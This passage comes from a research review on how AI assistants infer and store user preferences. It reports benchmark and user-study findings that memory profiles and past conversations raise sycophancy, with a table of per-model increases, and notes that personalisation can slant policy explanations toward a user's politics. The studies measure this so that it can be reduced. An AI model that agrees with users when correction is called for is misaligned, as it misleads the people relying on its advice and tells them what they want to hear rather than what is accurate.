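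Users may reveal even more by reacting to a draft. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), a benchmark for discovering unstated preferences, users normally only answer the assistant's questions. In a variant of its summarising task, the assistant also showed a draft summary each turn, and the user could comment on it instead of answering. Success rates rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. The harder setting, without drafts, remains the default because many real users write a short request and expect the assistant to take the lead.

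Trying to personalise a response can make it worse. In the *PrefDisco* (2025) benchmark, models had to discover a user's preferences and then solve a problem in a way that suited those preferences. In 29.0% of attempts, the personalised response was worse than a generic one. Mathematical reasoning suffered in every model tested, while social reasoning held up. The number of questions didn't explain the difference, so the models probably struggled to reason and adapt at the same time. Models have become much better at mathematics since 2025, so the damage may be smaller now.

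Asking matters most when an assistant is about to act on the user's behalf. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used interactions with many personas to train assistants that act without being prompted. In its user study, people preferred responses that asked before acting. The paper concludes that data from a population can show which kinds of preference matter, such as timing or independence, but can't fully determine how a particular user wants them applied.

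### What assistants store about their users

Deployed assistants rarely need a factor model to personalise their replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them put a profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before the current request. The profile therefore acts like the personas described earlier. Most of the paper's authors work at Meta, which makes one of these assistants.

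Deployed assistants can use data from well beyond the chat. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can use a person's whole web search history, and that the Meta AI app tailors responses with data from Facebook and Instagram. These descriptions of product features do not show whether the products infer preferences correctly or whether users get better answers.

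Users can check a written profile only if the product displays it. A prototype research assistant in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) goes further by proposing several ways to personalise a request, letting the user choose among them, and highlighting the passages of the finished report that it tried to tailor. With a display like this, the travel blogger whom FSPO wrongly described as "nature-loving" could have rejected that description before it shaped her volunteering advice. She would still have had to notice the mistake, and a long profile assembled over months contains far more to check.

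### Profiles that make a model agree

A stored profile may also make a model too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

The most realistic evidence comes from Jain and colleagues. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then placed these conversations, or a memory profile that a language model had extracted from them, before ten requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, rewriting them so that any student might have asked them. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the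 user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the responses, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
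| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Llama's result is shaky because the model produced nonsense when given 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases. Reading unrelated conversations of the same length also made Llama more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini by 9, so some of the effect of a long history does not come from information about the user.

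In a second test, two models explained possible government policies with and without a student's conversations as context, and the students themselves judged the explanations. Adding the conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's politics only when the model could infer the student's views accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. By the students' own ratings, GPT 4.1 Mini inferred their views accurately for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Better inference of preferences can therefore produce more slanted explanations, which only some users would welcome.

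Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a user's own profile from that of having any profile at all. They wrote 3,298 messages meant to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim, using the simulated users of PersonaMem-v2, and tested 14 models from several companies. An automated grader classified whether the agreement was inappropriate, and it matched the majority of human labels about 92% of the time.

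Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while another person's profile had little effect. All 14 models became more agreeable, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Swapping in another person's profile is a control that the FSPO and PReF trials lacked. It shows that models respond to the match between a profile and a user, though here in an undesirable way.

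When a long series of unrelated science and coding questions came between the profile and the message, the increase over having no context fell to 2.4 points. Conversations that revealed a persona raised agreement by about 2 points even without a profile, and even when the persona was a different one. Before any profile was added, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with those who seemed open to it.

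The messages were written to provoke agreement, so these figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues' conversations were real, but their memory profiles came from a research prompt, not a commercial product's memory feature. Neither study measures what happens to people who use a deployed assistant with its memory switched on.

Extracting a profile from past conversations may itself make a model more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) built a benchmark of simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and tested five language models with three memory systems. The models were more sycophantic with these memory systems than when they read the earlier conversations directly, and the extraction step accounted for a substantial part of the increase. A plausible reason is that a summary keeps the user's belief and drops the assistant's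 correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when a request calls for factual correction. The assistant would have to recognise such requests. Trials judged by users won't reliably show when it fails to, because users who enjoy being agreed with will rate the agreeable response higher.

People's recorded choices show a weak preference for agreement that depends on the setting. In the HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers judging responses to their own requests preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, the two shares were nearly equal. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less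 agreeable one.
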